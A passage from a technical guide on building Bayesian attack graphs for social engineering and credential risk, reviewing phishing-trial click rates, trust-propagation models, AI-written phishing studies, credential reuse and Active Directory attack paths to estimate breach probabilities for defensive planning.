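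Separate layers show how much protecting one channel reduces the risk. Suppose Anna's hijacked work email would deceive Ben with probability 0.1 and her hijacked private messaging account would do so with probability 0.3. If the attacker holds both accounts and the two attempts are independent, he deceives Ben with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37. Filtering internal email perfectly would lower this only to 0.3, because the attacker could still use the messaging account. A graph with one arrow between Anna and Ben would not distinguish the two channels.

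Jaafor and Birregah support the model with case studies, including an automated social engineering attack, an automated reverse attack, and people's interactions on social networks, blogs and forums. The later version, *Social Engineering Threat Assessment Using a Multi-Layered Graph-Based Model*, adds the detection of malicious credit card resellers and an attack that clones a person's profile from one site on another. These cases show that the layers can describe many kinds of attack, but they don't measure how often an attack through a hijacked colleague succeeds inside a company.

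#### Relationships on social networks

In *Analysis of users' protection from socio-engineering attacks*, Abramov, Tulupyev and Suleymanov (2018) used employees' social media accounts to estimate how intensively the employees communicate with one another. They converted this intensity into the probability on each arrow, which is the probability that an attack spreads from one employee to the next. In earlier studies, experts had supplied these probabilities. The probability that an attack succeeds along a whole chain is the probability of deceiving the first person multiplied by the probability on every later arrow.

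The type of relationship should matter too. In *Social Influence on the User in Social Network*, Khlobystova, Abramov and colleagues (2019) surveyed 145 people, mostly Russian university students, with a median age of 20. Respondents used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how likely they were to accept an invitation to join a group on VKontakte, a Russian social network, from a best friend, a colleague, a sibling and so on. Best friends scored highest. Colleagues scored about the same as relatives, university friends and school friends, and 37 respondents gave identical scores to colleagues, university friends and school friends.

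Khlobystova and Tulupyev, in *Approaches To Merging Linguistic Values*, list probabilities for the same relationships, obtained by converting verbal categories into numbers. The probability is 0.7838 for a best friend, 0.4074 for a colleague and 0.2938 for an ordinary friend. In their table for Instagram, liking someone's posts is assigned 0.34. When two networks give different values for a pair of people, the paper suggests either keeping the higher value or taking a weighted average. If two people are school friends on VKontakte (0.4443) and one likes the other's posts on Instagram, the first rule gives 0.4443. Always choosing the higher value will tend to overstate the risk if the individual estimates contain random errors.

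The four decimal places overstate the survey's precision. Accepting an invitation to an online group is a much smaller concession than giving away a password, the respondents were only predicting their own behaviour, and few of them were office workers. The survey is some evidence that people trust best friends more than colleagues, so a modeller could use it to rank the arrows. It gives little reason to enter 0.41 as the probability that an employee obeys a message from a hijacked colleague.

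Khlobystova and Abramov, in *The models separation of access rights of users to critical documents*, link the staff graph to the documents that each person can open. They compare two policies. Under the first, employees can open documents at only one level of sensitivity. Under the second, they can also open everything below that level. They prefer the first because fewer people can then expose the less sensitive documents. Suppose five people have access to secret documents and 20 others to ordinary ones, and the attacker compromises each person independently with probability 0.05. The attacker reaches the ordinary documents with probability 0.64 under the first policy and 0.72 under the second, and reaches the secret documents with probability 0.23 under both.

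Khlobystova and Abramov report no data, and their formula for an attack chain does not give a probability. It adds 1/p for the first person to the sum of ln(1/p) for the later arrows. If the first person is deceived with probability 0.5 and the attack spreads to a second with probability 0.5, the formula gives 2.69, but the correct probability is 0.25. If the first person's term is also ln(1/p), the most probable chain is the one with the smallest sum, and an ordinary shortest-path algorithm can find it. The modeller then has to convert the sum back to a probability by taking exp(−sum).

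#### Contacts at work

Lehominova and colleagues use company records instead of social media. For each pair of employees, they measure how many projects the two share, how often they communicate, whether one manages the other, and how many critical assets both can open. Each kind of contact has an intensity between 0 and 1 and a base probability p, which is the chance that the attack spreads when the intensity is 1. The attack fails to spread through one kind of contact with probability (1 − p) raised to the power of the intensity. A noisy-OR multiplies the four failure probabilities and subtracts the product from 1. If communication has a base probability of 0.3 and an intensity of 0.5, line management has a base probability of 0.2 and an intensity of 1, and the pair shares no projects or critical assets, the arrow's probability is 1 − 0.7^0.5 × 0.8, or 0.33.

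Many chains can lead to the same employee. Because they share links, as the electricity supplier's attack paths did, applying noisy-OR to all of them would overstate her risk. Lehominova and colleagues therefore keep only the most probable chain through each colleague who could be the last to contact her, and combine those. This shortcut makes the calculation manageable, but its estimate can be too low or too high. In the earlier example, Anna and Ben each had a 0.145 chance of compromise once messages from the other's hijacked account were included. If only Ben can reach Dana, with probability 0.5, her chance is 0.0725, but the shortcut gives 0.05 because it counts only the direct attack on Ben. In a denser network, the chains it keeps may still begin with the same person, and treating them as independent then pushes the estimate up.

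For the test, Lehominova and colleagues drew about ten of the 83 users at random and modelled the spread among them. They found that well-protected employees can become vulnerable through their position in the communication network. They set the sample size with a formula for estimating a proportion, allowing a margin of error of 25 to 30 percentage points. This formula is poorly suited to networks, because a sample of ten people includes only about 1% of the possible pairs among 83. Most chains through the real company would pass through someone outside the sample.

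#### Shared logins in a simulation

Baluta, Ramapantulu and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling the Effects of Insider Threats on Cybersecurity of Complex Systems*, study a different kind of spread, in which employees share logins with each other. They call these mistakes "unintentional insider threats", although nobody in the model is disloyal. Their simulation takes five main inputs: each user's vulnerability to deception, the probability that one user shares a login with another, the flaws in each computer, the connections between computers, and the rate of attacks. It tracks who is logged in to which computer over time, and at chosen moments it uses an attack graph to calculate what the attacker could reach next. A user's vulnerability can therefore change during the simulation, for example because of stress, which an ordinary attack graph does not allow.

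The test network has two users, Alice and Bob, each with a workstation, plus a web server and a database server. Alice's workstation has a flaw that an attacker can exploit with probability 0.9, and Bob's has no known flaw. When the two never share logins, the risk to Alice's workstation rises from 0.21 to 0.58 and then 0.83 as her vulnerability increases from 0.2 to 0.6 and then 0.9. Increasing Bob's vulnerability does not change the risk to any machine.

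If Alice and Bob share logins with probability 0.2, the risk to the database rises by up to 30% and the risk to Alice's workstation by up to 70%. Bob's vulnerability now affects the database because he can log in to Alice's workstation. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.9 increases the database's risk by 16%, while the same change for Alice doubles that risk. Baluta and colleagues conclude that a company can use the model to choose whom to train, and that training Bob is pointless when he shares no logins.

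They assumed all of these inputs and acknowledge that the model still needs to be validated and to include more than two users. The advice about Bob has another weakness. In the simulation, deceiving a user works only if their computer has a software flaw. A fake login page needs no such flaw, because the victim types in the password. If 0.9 were Bob's chance of doing that, the attacker would very probably get his login even if the company had fully patched his workstation.

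## Estimating how often phishing and phone deception succeed

In the previous section's example, a phishing message had to pass the mail filter, the recipient had to click the link and enter her login, and the login had to work. Researchers and security companies have mostly measured clicks, because tracked links record them automatically, so a modeller can replace the assumed click probability of 0.10 with field data. The other three probabilities are harder to find, and a published click rate can mislead a modeller who treats it as the chance that a real attack works.

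### The trial at UC San Diego Health

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed an experiment on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The hospital randomly assigned employees to a control group or to one of four kinds of training. It sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023, using ten messages in total, and counted a failure whenever someone clicked the link. The link led to a training page or, in the control group, an error page, so nobody could enter login details.

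The click rate depended heavily on the message:

| Subject of the message | Clicked | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.8% | 4,931 |
| Account login | 1.9% | 12,720 |
| Benefits enrolment | 7.6% | 14,691 |
| Shared document (Microsoft) | 9.0% | 15,683 |
| Shared document (OneDrive) | 9.2% | 18,438 |
| Shared document (Docusign) | 9.6% | 23,526 |
| Building evacuation | 10.3% | 17,359 |
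| Traffic ticket | 18.6% | 17,676 |
| Dress code | 27.7% | 4,954 |
| Vacation policy | 30.8% | 17,923 |

The median click rate is about 9.4%, so 0.10 was a reasonable guess for a typical lure. However, the strongest lure worked 17 times as often as the weakest. A lure's subject is also a poor guide to its click rate. Benefits enrolment and vacation policy both concern staff benefits, yet one drew four times as many clicks as the other.

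This spread supports adding a shared node for lure quality. Across the ten lures at this hospital, the standard deviation of the click rate is 79% of its average, nearly as high as the 98% for the Beta(1,49) distribution used earlier for stolen logins.

#### People who click again and again

In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked a phishing link, and by the end of the eighth month, 56% had done so at least once. A figure near 9.7% suits a model that defines an attempt as a single message, while 56% suits one that defines it as eight months of messages to the same person.

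The trial also shows how much employees differ. Suppose everyone received the eight most widely sent lures and clicked on each independently, at the average rate in the table above. The last column below gives the result:

| Employee clicked at least | Observed | Expected if all employees were alike |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 56% | 66% |
| Twice | 25.9% | 25% |
| Three times | 9.8% | 5.5% |
| Four times | 3.5% | 0.7% |

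Fewer people clicked at least once than this model predicts, but five times as many clicked on four or more messages. The comparison is rough, because one part of the staff received a different mix of messages and some employees left during the trial. Even so, a group of employees was clearly more susceptible than the rest. Ho and colleagues also cite a study by Gordon and co-authors, in which people who had failed at least five tests in two years still clicked more often than their colleagues after intensive training.

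These differences matter most when an attacker sends many messages to a few people. If the target is a database's only administrator, for example, her own record in past tests is more useful than the company average.

### How much training changes the rate

Employees in the training groups had 9.5% lower odds of clicking than those in the control group, an average difference of 1.7 percentage points. In the earlier campaign against 100 people, the same reduction in odds would lower the click probability from 0.10 to 0.091. Assuming independent responses, the chance of at least one stolen login would fall from 0.87 to 0.84. Halving the share of messages that pass the filter lowered that chance from 0.87 to 0.63.

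The effect of training also varied with the lure. For the account login message, 3.4% of the control group clicked, compared with 1.0% to 1.3% of the trained groups. For the vacation policy message, the most effective lure, training made almost no difference: 31.0% of the control group clicked, compared with 29.9% to 32.0% of the trained groups. A conditional probability table can represent this if training and lure quality are both parents of the click node. A fixed discount for training would exaggerate its value against a strong lure.

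The hospital also required every employee to take an annual general security course. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between clicking and how recently an employee had completed it. On this evidence, a modeller can leave out the arrow from the annual course to the click.

The effect was small partly because few people used the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees formally completed only 24%. Employees who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of a later click than those who received one and didn't finish, but people who finish training may already be more careful.

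Earlier randomised trials also found little benefit from training. According to Ho and colleagues, Lain and co-authors followed 14,000 employees of a company for 15 months and found that the trained group clicked more often than the control group. Caputo and co-authors found no significant difference over three rounds of tests.

Companies that sell training report far larger effects. Security Today's *Report Reveals Security Training Reduces Global Phishing Click Rates by 86%* (2025) reports results from KnowBe4, the vendor that also supplied the hospital's annual course. KnowBe4 found that 33.1% of employees interacted with a simulated attack before training, a higher rate than for any of the ten lures at UC San Diego. A fall in clicks over time is weak evidence that training works unless some employees are left untrained for comparison, because the later messages may be easier to recognise.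 In the San Diego trial, switching from the vacation policy message to the benefits message would have cut clicks by 75% without any training.

Training may do more good by increasing the number of reports. DomainTools, a security company, quotes Verizon's 2025 breach report as finding that about 21% of recently trained users reported simulated phishing, compared with a base rate of 5%. In the earlier model of a race between the first click and the first report, if 10% of users click and 5% report, the probability that a click comes first is 0.10/0.15, or 0.67. With 21% reporting, it falls to 0.32. The calculation assumes that reports arrive with the same timing as clicks, which these totals don't show, and that training caused the difference in reporting.

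### Phone calls and text messages

Many modellers take base rates from Verizon's annual analysis of security breaches. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) compares simulated attacks by voice call and text message with simulated attacks by email. The median rate of successful clicks was 40% higher in relative terms for the phone-based campaigns. The rates were 2% for phone and 1.4% for email, according to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), a press release from one of the companies that supplied the data.

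The 2% figure is a weak basis for estimating the probability that a phone call works, because it comes from only 35 campaigns and combines text messages with calls. A text message contains a link, and tapping it is roughly what the hospital's employees did. In a call, the equivalent event might be staying on the line, following an instruction or reading out a password, and these can have very different probabilities. Keepnet sells phone simulations, so it also has a commercial interest in showing that phones are the riskier channel.

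Verizon's median equals the lower of the two values tried earlier for the call to the server's administrator, but it describes campaigns sent to many employees, whereas that caller had prepared a story for one person. The ratio between channels may apply more widely than the rates themselves. If 6% of a company's employees click on a simulated phishing email, a possible starting value for a text message of similar quality is 6% × 1.4, or about 8%, with a wide range around it.

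Well-known cases can't supply the missing rate. Keepnet's press release mentions the 2023 breach of MGM Resorts, which began with a ten-minute call to the help desk, and a 2024 call in Hong Kong in which a faked likeness helped cost a multinational company $25 million. These cases show that the step belongs in the graph, but estimating its probability would also require the number of similar calls that failed. Keepnet also describes cloned voices, which are AI imitations of a particular person's voice, as cheap and increasingly hard to tell from the real person, but it doesn't give a success rate for calls that use them.

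These simulations also do not cover a stranger who turns up at the office. Someone who refuses a caller's request may still hold a door open for a stranger, so a modeller should give in-person deception its own probability instead of reusing the phone figure.

#### Shares of breaches

Verizon also reports that 16% of breaches began with phishing and 6% with pretexting, in which the attacker builds trust through an invented scenario. These are the probabilities that a breach began with each method, but an attack graph needs the probability that an attempt leads to a breach. Phishing could account for 16% of breaches even if attackers sent a billion messages and very few worked.

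The shares are useful for an annual estimate that skips the individual steps. If a company has a 0.10 chance of a breach in a year and resembles the companies in Verizon's data, its chance of a breach that begins with phishing is 0.10 × 0.16 = 0.016. This figure already includes the attempt probability and can serve as a check on the finished graph. If the graph gives a typical company a 0.3 chance per year of a breach through phishing, some of its inputs are probably too high.

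### Why a test rate differs from the rate in a real attack

A simulated campaign and a real one differ at several points in the chain, and the resulting errors go in different directions.

The hospital's security team configured its mail system to let the test messages through. This is sensible for measuring how people behave, but it means that the click rates apply only to delivered messages. In two of the months, the team made a mistake in the settings for one group of employees, and Microsoft's filter quarantined nearly all of their messages. Ho and colleagues excluded these data. If a filter stopped 95% of such messages, a click rate of 30.8% among people who receive the message would become 1.5% among people to whom the attacker sends it. A real attacker would try to avoid the filter, so the near-total block in those months isn't a reliable estimate of how well the filter would perform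 against a real attack.

The ten lures have an average success rate of 12.6%, but an attacker who knows which one works best will always use it and succeed about 31% of the time. Companies often want varied tests, including some that are easy to spot, so an average over such tests understates the danger from a skilled attacker.

**Staff who expect tests.** Employees at UC San Diego Health knew that the hospital ran phishing simulations, but not when. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a study of long-term phishing training, the company also told employees that it would simulate attacks. Knowing this could make people more suspicious of all email, and the measured rate would then be too low for a company that never runs tests. Ho and colleagues describe some evidence for this from a second study by Lain and co-authors, in which emails that only warned employees about the consequences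 of failing future tests worked as well as training. The measured rate could also be too high, because the hospital assured employees that their results would not affect their jobs, which may have made them less careful.

A click is the second event in the chain, and under the earlier assumptions only 40% of clicks yield a usable login. If the attack exploits a browser flaw, the attacker may need nothing more from the victim than the click. The click node can then have two outgoing arrows, one to the stolen login and one to control of the workstation. The second arrow carries the exploit's own success probability.

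To measure how often people enter their login details on a phishing page, a company can show a fake login page in its tests and count how many visitors submit the form, without recording what they type.

Ho and colleagues excluded employees who never logged in to their email during the study, since they could not have clicked and counting them would have made the click rate too low. They also excluded clicks from Microsoft's own systems, which open links automatically to check them. A company that takes its click rate directly from a testing dashboard should ask whether that rate includes these automatic visits, which would make it too high.

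These differences help explain why published rates vary so much:

| Source | What it measured | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Clicks by employees of one hospital, with the filter bypassed | 1.8% to 30.8%, depending on the lure |
| Verizon | Median click rate of simulated email campaigns | 1.4% |
| Verizon | Median click rate of simulated voice and text campaigns | 2% |
| Security Today, on KnowBe4 | Employees who interacted with a simulated attack before training | 33.1% |

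The highest email figure is more than 20 times the lowest, so the choice of figure matters more than any choice about the shape of the graph. It is better to start with the study whose lures, staff and definition of failure are closest to the case at hand, and then adjust its figure using the company's own data.

### Turning a study into a prior

A prior is a probability distribution that describes what the modeller believes before seeing the company's own results. The click rates of the ten lures at UC San Diego Health give a prior for the click rate of a new lure.

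Their average click rate is m = 0.1265 and the variance between them is v = 0.0099. A Beta(a, b) distribution with this average and variance has

a + b = m(1 − m)/v − 1 = 0.1105/0.0099 − 1 ≈ 10.2

and a = 0.1265 × 10.2 ≈ 1.3, which leaves b ≈ 8.9. The prior is therefore Beta(1.3, 8.9). It has about the same weight as observing ten recipients, of whom 1.3 clicked. This is very little for a trial with almost 20,000 participants, but what matters here is how much lures differ, and the trial included only ten.

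Now suppose a company sends a test message to 50 employees and two of them click. If they respond independently once the lure's quality is fixed, updating the Beta distribution only requires adding the clicks to a and the non-clicks to b:

Beta(1.3 + 2, 8.9 + 48) = Beta(3.3, 56.9)

The new average is 3.3/60.2, or 5.5%, which lies between the observed 4% and the prior 12.7%. If nobody had clicked, the estimate would be 1.3/60.2, or 2.2%. Using the raw rate of zero instead would have removed the phishing path from the graph because of a single test on 50 people.

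The 5.5% applies to that particular lure, sent again to similar employees. A real attacker will most likely use another one. Suppose the company tests three different lures, each on a separate group of 50 people, and the click rates are 4%, 6% and 8%. Adding the nine clicks and 141 non-clicks to the prior gives 10.3/160.2, or 6.4%. This treats the 150 people as if each had seen a different lure, when the company has tried only three. If the modeller instead treats the three lures as coming from the same population as the hospital's ten, the average click rate over all 13 is 11.1%.

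The better estimate depends on why the company's rates were low. If its employees are more careful than the hospital's, the next lure should also have a low success rate, and a figure near 6% is right. If the test messages were easier to spot, 11.1% is better. The company could tell the two explanations apart by using test messages whose difficulty is known because a vendor has already sent them to many other organisations. Otherwise, it is reasonable to run the graph with both values and check whether the ranking of defences changes.

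For a campaign, the modeller should keep the whole distribution of the click rate instead of its average. With Beta(1.3, 8.9), the chance that at least one of 100 people clicks is about 0.96. Treating the average of 12.7% as a fixed rate gives more than 0.999. This small difference grows once the modeller multiplies the click rate by the chance that a click leads to a working login.

#### Scores for individual people

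Many researchers have tried to estimate susceptibility from a person's characteristics instead of from test results. Papatsaroucha, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2026), in *Human Vulnerability Assessment in Cybersecurity*, reviewed methods published between 2017 and 2025. They sort the factors into four domains:

- psychological factors, such as personality
- cognitive factors, such as awareness and trust
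- behavioural factors, such as risky browsing
- a person's temporary state, such as alertness or time pressure

They treat age, training, past experience of attacks and the wider culture as moderators, which strengthen or weaken the other factors but are not vulnerabilities themselves.

They conclude that the field is fragmented and that most assessments are static and pay little attention to how vulnerability spreads between people. Static scores are a weakness in an attack graph because, if an employee is more likely to click when she is rushed, a questionnaire she filled in last spring can't show whether she is rushed today. One could add a node for time pressure with an arrow to each member of a team, which would also link their mistakes during a busy week.

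Such scores also cannot go directly into a conditional probability table, because a score of 70 out of 100 is not a probability. A company could convert scores into probabilities by grouping employees by score and measuring how often each group clicks on test messages. If people who score above 70 click on 15% of them and the rest click on 8%, the modeller can enter 0.15 and 0.08. If the two groups click equally often, the score adds no information to the graph.

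### Messages written by AI

AI could raise the probability that a phishing message succeeds by making it more convincing or more personal. It could also raise the number of attempts by making good messages easier to produce.

The most cited measurement is a 2024 experiment by Heiding and co-authors, which Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. An AI system researched its targets and wrote to them automatically, and 54% clicked. Messages by human experts did about as well, while only 12% of recipients clicked on ordinary phishing messages. This is close to the 12.6% average at UC San Diego Health, which makes the two sets of results somewhat easier to compare.

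The AI only matched the experts, so the experiment is not evidence that AI improves the success rate of messages an expert would have written anyway. AI's main effect would be to let attackers send such messages to people who would previously have received an ordinary one. If attackers personalise 5% of their messages by hand, the average click rate is 0.05 × 0.54 + 0.95 × 0.12, or 0.14. If AI lets them personalise half, the rate rises to 0.33. The two success probabilities in the table stay the same, and only the probability that the attacker uses a personalised lure changes. AI therefore changes little in this calculation for targets valuable enough that experts would have written to them by hand.

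To apply the result elsewhere, a modeller can scale the odds of a click. Personalisation raised these odds in the experiment from 0.12/0.88 to 0.54/0.46, a factor of 8.6. For a company with an ordinary click rate of 6%, the personalised rate would then be about 35%. Multiplying the click rate itself by 54/12, or 4.5, would give 27%, but this method fails for strong lures, since 4.5 × 0.308 is more than 1. Neither the 35% nor the 27% has been tested, and the gap between them is a fair indication of how uncertain such a transfer is.

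An older experiment summarised by Jackson and colleagues suggests the same uncertainty. In 2018, Seymour and Tully used machine learning to pick targets on social media and write to them. Between 30% and 66% of the targets clicked. The AI systems in both experiments are now old, so a modeller should treat 54% as a past measurement rather than an upper limit.

Better filters could offset much of this. In the 2024 experiment, Heiding and co-authors also asked the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to identify phishing messages, and it caught 97.25% of them with no false alarms. If a mail filter performed as well against real attackers, 0.0275 × 0.54, or 1.5%, of personalised messages would end in a click, compared with 12% of ordinary messages with no filter. The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that attackers would not change their messages in response. If the filter caught only 80%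 of personalised messages, the click rate would be 0.2 × 0.54, or 11%.

Evidence on the number of attempts is less direct. Jackson and colleagues cite counts by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, which recorded 274,681 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025. We can't tell from these counts how much of the increase AI caused. Verizon found that the median attacker in its data had researched or used AI help for 15 documented attack techniques. This suggests that attackers use AI for many purposes, but it doesn't measure whether their messages work better.

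#### The Berkeley network

Jackson and colleagues at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, aim to define when an AI model creates an intolerable risk of cyberattacks. They argue that developers should express such thresholds through a Bayesian network, the general type of model that includes Bayesian attack graphs. They use phishing as their example.

They divide the effect of AI on phishing into four parts: realistic content, targeting and personalisation, automated infrastructure, and volume. For each part they list countermeasures and evidence that could inform a node, such as tests of an AI model's abilities, reports on what attackers are doing, and studies of how employees respond. In their illustrative network, attack variables such as "AI Linguistic Mastery" and defence variables such as "Technical Email Filtering" together determine whether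 an employee opens a malicious email.

Most of these variables fit naturally into an attack graph. Realistic content and personalisation affect the probability of a click, automation and volume affect how many messages arrive, and filtering affects whether they reach anyone. The final node represents opening an email, which comes before clicking on a link in it, so the 54% click rate would be the wrong probability to enter there. To apply the network to a company's assets, a modeller would have to add nodes for the click, the login and the access the login gives.

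Jackson and colleagues present the network as an illustration and expect that finding the probabilities for its nodes will take the most work. They think reports from industry, government and universities contain enough information, but that extracting and combining it will take much more work. They also point out that there is no standard method for converting AI evaluation results into probabilities. For example, a test might show that a new model writes more fluent messages than the previous one, but the modeller still needs to know how many more people would click. Until someone measures that in the field, the number has to come from expert judgement.

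## Modelling the misuse of stolen or shared logins

In the earlier telephone call example, the administrator's password had its own node, separate from the call and the server. Most logins need their own node because several attacks can yield the same login and several systems may accept it.

An employee may type her password into a fake page, malware may collect it from her browser, or a colleague she shared it with may lose it. If phishing yields the login with probability 0.12 in a year and malware does so with probability 0.09, noisy-OR gives a probability of 1 − 0.88 × 0.91, or about 0.20, that at least one of them does. Each system that accepts the login then needs only the AND condition described earlier, which requires both the credential and a channel to the system.

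A single node also shows where each defence acts. A mail filter weakens only the arrow from phishing, and closing an account on one server removes only the arrow to that server.

### One login that opens two systems

Suppose an attacker must enter both the accounting system and the bank portal to send a fraudulent payment. One login opens both, and he steals it with probability 0.2, so the probability that he can send the payment is also 0.2.

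A modeller who leaves out the credential node might give each system its own probability of 0.2 and multiply them, which gives 0.04 for an attacker who needs both. This is five times too low, and with three systems the result would be 25 times too low. If the attacker needed only one of the two systems, the same mistake would overstate the risk, giving 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36 instead of 0.2. *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Matthews, Mace and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a smaller error, from an ordinary network in which two routes to a web server share a starting point. The exact probability is 0.7104, but treating the routes as independent gives 0.7795.

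Obstacles specific to one system can still be independent. If the attacker can reach the accounting system's login page with probability 0.9 and the bank portal's with probability 0.5, he enters both with probability 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09.

Sometimes the two systems have separate accounts, but the employee may have chosen the same password for both. Suppose she did so with probability 0.3, and the attacker steals any given password with probability 0.2, independently if the passwords differ. The chance that he can enter both systems is then 0.2 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.09. A company that forbids reuse but can't check for it should use a figure between 0.04 (no reuse) and 0.2 (certain reuse).

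### What exactly the attacker holds

A true-or-false node is too coarse when some systems require more than a password, often a second factor such as a code from the employee's phone. After she logs in, the service gives her browser a session token, a piece of data that keeps her logged in, and anyone who copies the token can use the service as her. Google Cloud reports that attackers get past standard defences by collecting long-lived session tokens.

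The example node below describes one employee. Her company's old file server accepts a password alone, but its mail service also requires a second factor.

| What the attacker holds | Probability | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | Nothing |
| Password only | 0.12 | File server |
| Password and second factor | 0.02 | File server and mail |
| Live session token for mail | 0.05 | Mail, until the token expires |
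| Administrator login, with its second factor | 0.01 | File server, mail and the power to create accounts |

The attacker can enter the file server with probability 0.12 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.15, and the mail with probability 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.08. He can enter both with probability 0.03, which is higher than the 0.012 given by multiplying the two totals.

These states must be mutually exclusive. If an attacker could steal a password and a token separately and hold both, the modeller would need either an extra state or two true-or-false nodes. An administrator login differs from the other states because it describes what the account may do, not how its owner proves her identity. In a larger graph, it is clearer to give each administrator's account its own node and states.

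### Chains from one account to the next

An attacker can use logins left on one machine to reach others. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) calls this an identity snowball attack and illustrates it with Kerberos, a widely used login system. When Alice logs in, her computer stores a ticket that lets it act on her behalf without asking for her password again. An attacker who controls the computer can use the ticket to take over every machine on which Alice has administrator rights. The attacker then looks for the tickets of other people who have logged in to those machines, and repeats the process.

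Their graph has nodes for machines, accounts and security groups (sets of accounts that share permissions). It uses four kinds of arrow:

- from a machine to an account that has logged in to it
- from an account to a group it belongs to
- from an account to a machine it administers
- from a group to a machine it administers

Dunagan and colleagues built this graph for one organisation with 197,631 machines, using 8.5 days of records from March 2007. They picked 1,000 machines at random from those where someone had logged in. From 981 of them, an attacker could reach more than 1,000 others. Their software then proposed permissions and logins to remove, such as administrator rights for groups with thousands of members. After ten rounds and 1,745 accepted changes, an attacker could reach that many machines from only 41 of a fresh sample of 1,000.

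These calculations assume that every arrow works, so they show the furthest an attacker could get. A Bayesian version needs a probability for each arrow. Suppose the attacker takes over a workstation with probability 0.2, a server administrator logs in to it during the period with probability 0.3, and the attacker manages to use her ticket with probability 0.9. He then reaches her server with probability 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.054. If the company's most powerful administrator logs in to that server with probability 0.5, and stealing his ticket also works with probability 0.9, the attacker gains full control with probability 0.054 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.024. Companies can estimate the two login probabilities, 0.3 and 0.5, from login records, which is unusual for steps that depend on people.

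Most recent work concerns Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions on Windows networks. The tool BloodHound maps such a network and finds the path with the fewest steps from the attacker's entry point to Domain Admin, the most privileged account. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2021) calculates which arrows a defender should remove if the attacker takes the shortest path. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) describes another goal, reducing the number of ordinary accounts that can reach Domain Admin.

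The shortest path is the most probable one only if all the steps are about equally hard. A path of three steps that each succeed with probability 0.9 has a 0.73 probability of success, whereas a path of two steps that each succeed with probability 0.5 has a probability of 0.25. The thesis *Enhancing Network Resilience through Machine Learning-powered Graph Combinatorial Optimization* (2023) discusses a model in which the attacker looks for a path with a high success rate rather than the shortest one. This model is closer to a Bayesian attack graph, which must also combine all the paths the attacker could take.

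In 2009, Dunagan and colleagues knew of no snowball attack on the internal network of a large company. SpecterOps (2025), the company behind BloodHound, has since described one by the group Storm-0501. The group stole one credential after another until it had Domain Admin privileges, then moved into the victim's cloud accounts.

### Removing the cycles

Login graphs contain many cycles. For example, Alice may administer a machine that Bob uses while Bob administers one that Alice uses, so either account can lead to the other. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) covers three approaches to Bayesian attack graphs, all of which eliminate cycles before calculating probabilities.

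Deleting an arrow is the simplest way to break a loop, but it can remove a real attack path. Suppose the attacker steals Alice's login directly with probability 0.2 and Bob's with probability 0.3. Bob's login leads to Alice's with probability 0.5, and Alice's leads to Bob's with probability 0.4. The attacker obtains Alice's login with probability 1 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.32. Deleting the arrow from Bob to Alice would reduce this to 0.2. Keeping both arrows and recalculating the two probabilities until they settle gives 0.36, which is too high because Alice's login then counts as a route to itself.

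A safer method is to unfold the graph into layers, as in the earlier example of Anna and Ben. Matthews and colleagues leave the graph unchanged. Their algorithm traces the paths that lead to a node and stops whenever a path returns to a node already counted. In their worst case, a graph of 15,000 nodes took about 155 minutes. The algorithm multiplies probabilities as if they were independent. Its average error was 0.011 on small graphs without cycles, but it could be much larger on a graph in which one login opens several required systems.

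Matthews and colleagues also show that the chance of reaching a node is well defined even when the graph has cycles. This suggests a simple simulation in which the modeller randomly decides which thefts and arrows work, follows the working arrows from the attacker's starting point, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs that reach Alice's login estimates the probability that the attacker reaches it. Each login has one outcome per run, so the method also handles reuse correctly.

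### How often breaches begin with a valid login

Published figures for the share of breaches involving credential misuse range from 9% to almost 90%, mainly because they measure different things. Verizon found that credential abuse was the first step in 13% of breaches, compared with 31% for software flaws. Credential abuse had been the most common first step a year earlier, but Security Point Break (2026) notes that the fall is partly due to Verizon's decision to count pretexting separately. Stolen credentials accounted for 9% of the cases that Mandiant, Google's security company, investigated in 2025, according to SecurityWeek.

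The share is higher if it includes logins that attackers used later in the attack. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives 39% for credential abuse at any stage. Sophos (2026), which also counts phishing and password guessing, traced 67% of its cases to attacks on identity. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) has the loosest definition, counting any case in which a weakness in identity systems played a material role.

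| Source | Cases | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecurityWeek, on Mandiant | Mandiant's investigations in 2025 | Stolen credentials as the first step | 9% |
| Verizon | 19,905 breaches, without errors and insider misuse | Credential abuse as the first step | 13% |
| Center for Internet Security | Breaches in Verizon's report | Credential abuse at any stage | 39% |
| Sophos | 661 cases, November 2024 to October 2025 | Any identity-related attack as the root cause | 67% |
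| Palo Alto Networks | The company's own investigations | Identity weaknesses that played a material role | Almost 90% |

The gap between 13% and 39% means that in roughly two thirds of the breaches involving credential abuse, the attacker had already got in some other way. The graph therefore needs credential nodes at later stages of the attack as well as at entry points. Because these figures are shares of breaches, modellers can use them to check the finished graph but not to set the probability that a stolen login works.

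### How much a second factor helps

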